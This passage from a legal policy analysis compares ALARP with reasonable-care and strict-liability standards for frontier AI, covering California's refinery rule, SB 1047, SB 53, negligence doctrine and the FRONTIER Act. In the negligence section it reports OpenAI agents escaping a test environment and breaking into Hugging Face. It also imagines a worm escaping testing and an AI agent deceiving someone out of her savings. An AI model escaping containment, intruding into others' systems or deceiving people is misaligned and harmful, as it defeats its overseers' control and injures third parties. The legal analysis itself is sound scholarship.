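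Some of the staff and Griffon visited Britain in March 2014 to see the system in operation. One HSE inspector told them that he initially rejected almost every safety report he received, and that the negotiation that followed was worth more than the report. HSE inspected each refinery 10 to 15 times a year and issued three or four shutdown notices a year under its major hazard rules. The staff were impressed, but they rewrote the recommendation without the term "safety case". The Board softened it again before approving it unanimously that November.

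| Text | How far to reduce risk | What the regulator does with the company's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Board's draft, December 2013 | ALARP | Must accept it before the refinery can operate |
| Staff proposal, May 2014 | ALARP | Reviews it and requires improvements before accepting it |
| Board's final recommendation, November 2014 | "ALARP or similar" | Reviews it |
| California's rule, 2017 | "The greatest extent feasible" | Can ask to see it |

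Griffon voted for the final version and left the safety case model to a public hearing planned for 2015 (*Comments from Board Member Griffon*). According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014), Cal/OSHA's September draft already used "the greatest extent feasible", and the Board's chairman praised it for addressing many of the report's concerns.

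California adopted its refinery rule in May 2017. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the state official in charge of workplace regulation called it the most protective in the nation for refinery workers and nearby communities. The rule requires refineries to look for damage such as corrosion and to consider the most effective kinds of safeguard first, starting with designs that remove a hazard altogether.

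When a county near San Francisco earlier proposed the same words, "the greatest extent feasible", the Board's staff described them as very similar to ALARP. The comparison seems fair. Under the approved text, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017), a refinery that rejects a safety recommendation as infeasible must justify this in writing and cannot rely on cost alone. As under ALARP, the default is that the company adopts the safeguard.

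California did not copy the British regulator's role. A refinery does not have to submit its analysis for review, and it audits its own compliance every three years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board acknowledged in 2021, in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, that the rule did not do everything it had asked, but closed the recommendation as an "acceptable alternative action". The Board was more satisfied with California's disclosure requirement, under which refineries must file a public form every year with indicators of how well their safety systems are working. Messer's *Board Action Report* (2026) records that the Board closed its disclosure recommendation in March 2026 without calling California's response an alternative.

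The petroleum association challenged the state's rules in court. CalEPA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the agency proposed changes to a parallel set of accident-prevention rules as part of a court-approved resolution of the association's lawsuits. In the *WSPA v. DIR Settlement Agreement* (2025), the state also agreed to put amendments to the refinery rule through public comment. More than a decade after the fire, California was still revising its response.

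California's refinery rule required something like ALARP from a dangerous industry without using the name. Cal/OSHA could use "feasible," already a familiar term in American workplace law, without asking anyone to accept a British system. SB 1047's drafters could also have written "the greatest extent feasible," so the refinery rule weakens any claim that California's legal tradition ruled out such a duty.

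### Would ALARP have needed a regulator?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the American law professor Rena Steinzor questioned in her 2011 article *Lessons from the North Sea* whether British safety cases would work in the United States. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites her among critics who expected safety cases to turn into self-regulation by industry. They were concerned partly that the United States lacked the will to give its regulators enough money, expertise and power to challenge what companies wrote.

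The Board's staff accepted much of this criticism. They wrote that without a competent regulator, a safety case is "a lifeless document sitting on a shelf" and the criticism becomes valid, but they thought California could build such a regulator. They also quoted a local branch of the United Steelworkers, which said refineries were already regulating themselves under the existing rules.

SB 1047 would not have created a regulator of this kind even before the August amendments. According to the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the proposed Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, accredited auditors, published anonymized safety reports and advised the Attorney General on violations. It would not have been able to reject a protocol or order another safeguard. The committee emphasized that the bill did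 not create a licensing regime.

The June version of SB 1047 did include one check before release. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. This was the closest the bill came to a British safety case, although a private auditor would have issued the certificate. The enrolled bill instead required a yearly audit, and a developer could release its model without waiting for the auditor's approval.

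Calvin explained that the sponsors dropped the Division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". They gave the Government Operations Agency the Division's jobs of updating the computing threshold, issuing guidance and regulating auditors. They would also have expanded a supervising board from five members to nine, adding expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. But nine board members could not have done the work of HSE's inspectors, who spend about 70 percent of their time on inspections at major onshore sites.

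The loss of the Division is a poor explanation for the absence of ALARP. During the several months the Division was in the bill, the drafters could have paired an expert body with ALARP, but they used "reasonably exclude" and then "reasonable assurance" instead.

A court could also apply ALARP without a regulator, since judges created the test in a case about a miner's death. But applying it means repeatedly deciding what more a company could do, and HSE usually decides this by pointing to recognized good practice. Frontier AI has little settled practice, and Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in the field. An Attorney General would have had to hire experts to show that another safeguard was available.

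But he would also have needed experts to prove a lack of reasonable care. The shortage of expertise gives us reason to expect any open-ended safety standard to work badly in this field. It is a stronger objection to ALARP because the state would have to examine more safeguards, including those that cost more than their expected benefit.

### Burden of proof and fair notice

The AI bills relied on civil penalties and injunctions, which gave legislatures more freedom to copy the reverse burden in British law than they would have had with criminal penalties. In an American criminal trial, the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of the offense beyond reasonable doubt, although a state can make the defendant prove some defenses. California used its greater freedom in civil cases in SB 53, which makes a company prove that it did not retaliate against a whistleblower.

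California could also have adopted gross disproportion without the reverse burden of proof. The British Act puts the duty and the burden of proof in different sections. A California version could have required the Attorney General to prove that a safeguard was available and that its cost was not grossly disproportionate. Developers would still have had to install more safeguards than under the Hand formula.

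The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a TechEquity principle that would reverse the burden of proof by making developers demonstrate that their tools do not create harm. The committee didn't write that principle into the bill's enforcement provisions. It may have thought the burden unfair or politically impossible, or seen no need for it because developers would have to produce certifications and audits.

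American workplace law suggests a more general preference for making the government identify the missing safeguard. Besides its specific standards, the Occupational Safety and Health Act imposes a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. In *National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973), a foreman had died after riding on construction equipment. A federal appeals court held that the Labor Department had to specify what the employer should have done and show that those steps were feasible and likely to help. In the British *Chargot* case, which also involved a death on a construction vehicle, the prosecution did not have to identify specific breaches.

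The American rule gives a company fair notice, because the company learns which precaution the government thinks it should have taken and can dispute that claim. ALARP is deliberately less specific. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board saw an advantage in British regulators' power to require a plant to reduce a risk further without first writing a new rule, since American rulemaking is slow. A company could see that power as a way for regulators to change its obligations without warning.

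That objection is weaker than it looks. HSE can issue an improvement notice, which tells a company what is wrong and gives it time to fix the problem. An American legislature could have allowed penalties only after a developer ignored a similar notice. The bills' standards were also hardly more precise than ALARP. Developers had no official guidance on what "unreasonable" meant in New York's ban, whereas HSE has published a good deal of guidance on gross disproportion. The choice of "unreasonable risk" therefore suggests that fair notice was not the drafters' main concern.

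### Resistance to proving safety

Opponents of SB 1047 attacked "reasonable assurance" as a demand for proof, even though the bill said the term did not mean certainty. They would presumably have fought harder against an ALARP duty, which requires showing that no further safeguard was reasonably practicable. The oil industry's letter and lawsuits in California also suggest this.

This explains why an ALARP duty would have had trouble getting through the legislature, but not why it was missing from the start. A developer with ambiguous test results could satisfy ALARP by adopting every practicable safeguard, because ALARP accepts that some risk will remain, but might still have lacked the "reasonable assurance" that the June draft of SB 1047 demanded. Drafters willing to demand that assurance had no obvious reason to think ALARP too strict to propose.

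ALARP might have answered one of the industry's complaints, that companies could not foresee or exclude every misuse of a model. ALARP would not have required this, because the duty concerns the safeguards companies can practicably adopt. Complying would have cost them more than reasonable care, but required less certainty than the wording they opposed.

By August 2024, all the pressure was for a weaker standard. Replacing "reasonable assurance" with a duty stricter than ordinary negligence would have undone much of the sponsors' compromise with their critics, so industry resistance is a good explanation for the sponsors' choice that month.

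Calvin's explanation for the choice of reasonable care is still the best supported. Reasonable care was the ordinary standard of American tort law, so courts knew it and the sponsors could present it as a duty companies already had. ALARP would have been hard to enforce without an expert regulator, but there is no sign that the drafters rejected it for that reason. The evidence that they did so because of the burden of proof or fair notice is even weaker.

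In New York, Bores modeled his bill on SB 1047 and kept its phrase "unreasonable risk". Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left the choice of safeguards largely to the developers, so it had no standard of care for ALARP to replace. California thus requires AI developers to write the kind of document that Steinzor's fellow critics distrusted, but no regulator has to accept it and developers have no duty to keep reducing the risk.

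## Does ordinary negligence law fill the gap, and who wants to change it?

SB 53 does not require developers to keep reducing risk, but it leaves the common-law duty of reasonable care in place, as does New York's amended RAISE Act. A company that fully follows its published framework can therefore still lose a negligence case if it releases a dangerous model carelessly. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise.

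### Published frameworks as evidence

The transparency laws may make negligence easier to prove. Suppose four developers promise in their frameworks that outside experts will test a model's safeguards for two weeks, and a fifth allows three days. If someone uses the fifth company's model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can download the other four frameworks without a court order, show them to the jury, and argue that a reasonable developer tests for two weeks.

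A company's breach of its own framework is only limited evidence of negligence. American courts generally let a jury hear that a defendant broke its own safety rules, but they don't treat the breach as proof, because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. If the fifth company had promised two weeks and stopped after three days, it could argue that three days was reasonable and that it had promised more than the law required, though a jury might not be persuaded.

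If every developer allowed only three days, the plaintiffs would need to rely on *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had picked up the weather forecast and taken shelter. The tug owners argued that their industry had not generally adopted receivers. Learned Hand, who later wrote the barge opinion with the formula, replied that an industry's common practice is usually reasonable but never sets the legal standard, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

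Longer outside testing resembles the radios in *The T.J. Hooper* in some ways. Developers already know how to buy it, and eleven more days would be a small burden compared with a mass-casualty attack. A jury could therefore find that the whole industry had been careless. The case is much less help to a plaintiff who says the company should have used a test that nobody had invented or shown to work. Radios were already on sale in 1928, but many of the safety methods a jury might want in frontier AI are still research projects.

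### Is a broken promise negligence in itself?

Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself establish a breach of the duty of care. The doctrine applies only if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered, and the violation caused that harm. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by proving that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. This shifts the burden of proof to the company, much as British safety law does.

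Failing to publish a framework would rarely support such a claim, because the lack of a published framework doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Breaking a commitment in the framework would be a stronger basis. Suppose a company committed to two weeks of testing but stopped after three days. If the remaining days would have revealed the weakness that an attacker used, the violation of SB 53 contributed to the harm.

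A court might still hesitate to adopt a company's framework as the standard of care. Judges borrow a standard from a safety statute because the legislature has already decided how much care people should take, but the company, not California's legislature, decided that two weeks of testing was necessary. On the other hand, the legislature did order companies to follow the frameworks they wrote, and it was plainly worried about catastrophes. Courts will most likely treat a company's violation of its framework as strong evidence of negligence and let the jury decide.

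Automatic liability would also give lawyers more reason to keep frameworks vague. The company that promised two weeks of testing would be presumed negligent if it tested for only three days, while a company that tested for three days without promising anything would not.

### Where negligence claims are likely to fail

Negligence law would work best after an accident that starts inside an AI developer. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers asking a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In cases like these, the victim can find out whose model caused the damage, no outside criminal is involved, and the developer can probably afford to pay.

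Victims of an attack with a biological weapon would have a much harder time proving negligence. They may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. If he ran an open model on his own computer, its developer has no record of what he asked. If he used a company's chatbot, the company holds the logs, the test results and the emails about whether to delay the release. The plaintiffs must get these through litigation before they can show what the company did wrong.

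They would then have to prove causation even though someone else committed the crime, and showing that the crime was foreseeable may not be enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, because the judges thought such lawsuits undesirable or unmanageable. Other courts have refused to give manufacturers that protection, so the families of people killed in the same attack could win in one state and lose in another.

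The size of the harm is another obstacle. Judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate, according to the same article. Courts also cannot collect more than a company has, so a developer that would be bankrupt after $50 billion in damages has no additional financial reason to prevent $5 trillion in damage.

Lawsuits are also slow, and most end in a settlement that sets no precedent. Even a correct judgment in 2032 about how a company tested a model in 2026 might give developers little guidance on the models they would be building by then.

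### The chatbot cases

Courts have begun to hear negligence claims against AI developers, but for a different kind of harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence. The judge had to assume the mother's allegations were true, so the ruling established only that she could try to prove them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided what care the company owed.

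In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan places *Garcia* in the first major batch of tort suits about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind modern AI systems. Several of the later complaints are against OpenAI. He also notes that legislatures changing AI liability rules have mostly had in mind harms such as chatbot-induced suicides.

*Garcia* helps victims of a catastrophe by undermining any claim that developers owe no duty for what their models do. It doesn't solve these victims' main problems, because in a chatbot case the victim was using the defendant's product, the conversations are usually on record, no third person committed a crime, and the damages are small enough for the company to pay. Chatbot cases will probably keep coming, so judges can refine the rules from one case to the next, whereas a standard for mass-casualty risks might have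 to come from the first disaster.

### Improving negligence law

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 article on tort law, wants to keep negligence as the main basis for liability. He says most legal scholars who have written about AI preferred other rules, often with self-driving cars or medical devices in mind. He thinks foundation models need the most general and flexible standard available because they do so many different things.

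Ramakrishnan proposes two changes, both of which courts could make without new legislation. The first would widen the duty of care. Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, so someone who loses her savings because an AI agent deceived her may have no claim, even though a person who deceived her in the same way would have committed fraud. Ramakrishnan would let victims sue the developer for economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

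The second would make a breach easier to prove. Product liability law already has a "malfunction doctrine", under which the buyer of a new car whose steering suddenly fails may not have to identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would add a similar rule to negligence law. If a model did something like a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could go to the jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Hugging Face, for example, could have relied on the break-in itself. Product liability might not have helped it, because OpenAI was testing the models internally, and Ramakrishnan says product liability covers internal use poorly.

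The malfunction rule would deal with the plaintiff's worst disadvantage, which is that the defendant holds the evidence. The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to build a model that never malfunctions. A jury that sees only the harm may assume that the company was careless and make it pay for an accident that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which would be close to strict liability. The rule also fits misuse less well. When a person uses a model to help make a weapon, the model may be doing what its user asked, and the plaintiff would have to argue that the public legitimately expects it to refuse.

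Ramakrishnan himself thinks no change to liability rules would be enough. A developer that looks for dangers and finds one creates evidence against itself, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage research that everyone else depends on. A plaintiff can argue that failing to test was itself negligent, but must then show what the test would have found. He calls after-the-fact liability "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI. He wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

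### Strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that any state could adopt. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so nobody would have to wait for the courts to do so. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm and could not argue in defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

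The bill counts harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does more than $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Deaths can be added up over twelve months and across all of a developer's models, so the bill could apply to a large number of chatbot-related suicides as well as to a single attack. SB 53, by contrast, covers only single incidents.

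Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could then seek a share from the others. Victims would therefore not have to work out which developer was responsible when one company had built on another's base model. Businesses that merely use the model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to them. A developer that releases its model's weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. Negligence claims would survive, so families could still bring them if an attack killed 99 people.

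The best argument for strict liability is that the victims don't have to prove what happened inside the company. The developer knows more about its model than any court will, and it would have to weigh the full harm when deciding what to do. But this would not necessarily make it buy more safeguards than negligence law does. In the earlier example, a $12 million filter reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 0.3% to 0.1%. Suppose that courts always notice when the filter is missing. The company's expected cost each year depends on how much it could pay before going bankrupt:

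| Rule | Most the company can pay | Expected cost without the filter | Expected cost with the filter | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $10 billion | $30 million | $12 million | Add it |
| Strict liability | $10 billion | $30 million | $22 million | Add it |
| Negligence | $5 billion | $15 million | $12 million | Add it |
| Strict liability | $5 billion | $15 million | $17 million | Leave it out |

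Under negligence, buying the $12 million filter frees the company from liability altogether. Under strict liability, the company still has to pay if the attack happens despite the filter. If it can pay only $5 billion, the filter saves it $10 million in expected damages, so the filter isn't worth buying and the company has less reason to take care than it would under negligence.

The result changes if breach is hard to prove. If victims could win a negligence case only one time in three, the $10 billion company would face an expected cost of $10 million without the filter and would leave it out. Under strict liability it would still add the filter. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether hidden evidence or limited assets is the bigger problem. Hidden evidence is probably the bigger problem when the company can pay the damages. No developer could pay for the very largest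 disasters, so a state adopting the model bill would presumably also want compulsory insurance, which the bill does not require.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because developers don't receive all the benefits their models create. Suppose a company gives away a model that saves users $200 million a year but earns the company only $5 million. Even with the filter, the model carries $10 million of expected harm each year. Under strict liability, the company would lose money by releasing it, although the public would be far better off with it. Under negligence, the company could release it if it took reasonable care. A supporter of the model bill could answer that the 5,000 people who might die did not agree to risk their lives for everyone else's savings. That is a fair argument for compensation, but a public fund could provide it without discouraging the release.

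### Protection for developers that publish

Illinois's SB 3444 would instead shield developers from liability for critical harms if they publish safety documents and do not act intentionally or recklessly.

There is a serious argument for a law that protects developers from lawsuits if they look for dangers and publish what they find. Fear of being sued may discourage them from looking, and the law could reduce that fear. It would also keep juries from judging a release with hindsight, and developers would know in advance what they had to do, which they can't know under a general duty of reasonable care.

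The objection is that the developer would still decide how safe to be. Under the Hand formula, a court would require the $12 million filter in the earlier example. But a company could publish a protocol that omits the filter, release the model, and owe nothing to the families of the 5,000 people killed unless they could prove recklessness. Under SB 53, the families could still sue for negligence.

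SB 3444 might not encourage companies to investigate, because recklessness usually depends on what the defendant knew or had reason to know. A company that tests thoroughly, finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway could lose its protection, while a company that runs a few superficial tests and reports them honestly would have a better chance of keeping it. A narrower law could avoid this by barring plaintiffs from using a company's test results against it, but plaintiffs would then lose some of their best evidence.

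### Independent verification

Another group of proposals would have outside experts judge a developer's safety before anyone gets hurt. An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 combined this with legal protection. It would have helped developers defend themselves in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. The argument for the combination is that experts who have examined a model can judge reasonable care better than a jury, and that companies will be more willing to let outsiders examine their models if they get legal protection in return.

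The policy group ARI accepts outside verification, but under its blueprint no examination by the government or a private verifier would give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption in its favor. The developer could still use a good report in court as evidence of care, and a bad report would greatly help plaintiffs if the developer released the model anyway.

ARI would give verifiers some protection from liability at first, while government examiners check the same risks, and withdraw it once the public depends on the verifiers' work. It thinks few outcomes would be worse than a thriving verification industry that isn't liable for its own negligence.

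The main weakness of private verification is that developers would pay the people who judge them. ARI would send the fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer, and rotate the examiners. Those rules seem sensible, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a verifier that loses one client may lose much of its business. ARI also says no healthy market for this work exists yet, so it would have the government do all the examinations in the first phase.

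### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress is also considering private verification in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on July 23, 2026. Like SB 53, the bill would require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would also need a yearly compliance audit and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

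Over the previous three years, a large developer under the bill must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would include a well-funded company with few customers, which SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold leaves out. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so the official could not extend the definition to companies below them if cheaper training methods made small models dangerous.

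The reporting duty is broader than California's. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives counts any loss of control of a frontier model, or any theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Under this text, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July escape of its agents.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

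The bill's test covers only half of the Restatement's definition of unreasonable risk, because it weighs the activity as a whole but not how someone carries it out. Suppose a model brings the public $1 billion of benefits a year and carries $30 million of expected harm, and a $12 million filter would prevent $20 million of that harm. The model easily passes the bill's test without the filter, but under negligence law the developer should have added it. The Under Secretary could perhaps close this gap through the minimum requirements for frameworks, but the bill's definition alone doesn't close it.

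The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give an IVO a strong reason to report problems. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the IVO's license if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. To protect itself, an IVO might recommend more safeguards than it thinks necessary. That would be better for the public than recommending too few, but it could make the IVO's warnings harder to take seriously.

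The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and that the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

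The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but a risk can be present today even though the harm may be years away. Read literally, the definition would extend the power to any model that currently poses a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. The power would then be broader in one respect than New York's repealed ban, because the model's benefits would not count. A court would more likely require some urgency.

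It would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That clause could matter immediately, because ARI says the Trump administration has regularly been blocking releases under unspecified criteria.

### Which state laws would survive?

Section 9 of the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws it is aimed at. A state might argue that obligations already in force are not new, so the wording alone could lead to a lawsuit.

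Generally applicable laws would survive, and negligence is one of them. A family could still sue a developer for carelessness after an attack.

It is less clear whether Congress would preempt a new version of SB 1047. A state law that required frontier developers to take reasonable care would not be generally applicable, so the clause preserving such laws would not protect it. But it would need that protection only if it fell into one of the three prohibited areas, and a duty to take reasonable care is not a duty to publish, undergo an audit or report an incident. The same reasoning applies to the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill. On this reading, Congress would displace California's mild law and leave the state free to pass a much stricter one. A court might still find that the stricter law interfered with the federal scheme, but the text leaves room to argue that it would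 survive.

The FRONTIER Act came out of a discussion draft that would have left states less room to regulate, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how companies build AI models, while sparing state rules on how people use them. The suspension would likely have covered a duty of care that began before training, like SB 1047's. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said of such a provision that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

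Fiefia's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader opposing it. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it next year.

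Supporters of federal preemption argue that developers release the same model everywhere and gain nothing from satisfying fifty regulators. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade association CCIA, told the panel that Keith covered that a harmonized national approach is what matters. The argument is strong where state laws conflict, but weaker for frontier safety laws, because the three that exist are so similar that a company can reuse most of its paperwork. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it can't be used to judge the cost of three laws that apply to a few very large companies.

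Opponents worry that Congress will remove state protections and then fail to update its own. When the June draft came out, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preventing states from acting "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Under ARI's blueprint, compliance with a federal duty would replace a state requirement only if the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well.

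Trahan has since moved in that direction. On November 19 she released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect the public more than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was not yet public. A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly more protective than a 15-day one, but it is harder to say whether New York's law, with more detailed frameworks but no whistleblower section, protects people more than a federal law with less detailed frameworks and a whistleblower section. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare whole statutes or single provisions, and industry would probably face several sets of rules in the meantime.

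*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the revision and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee as of early December 2026. In September, Obernolte had told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. They will hold 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, but most bills need 60 votes there, and President Trump could veto any that pass. His administration has asked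 for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so a federal law that lets stricter state laws stand would need either his consent or many Republican votes to override a veto.

Trump has also tried to act without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president cannot abolish state laws by order. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether the task force would win a ruling before Congress passed a statute.
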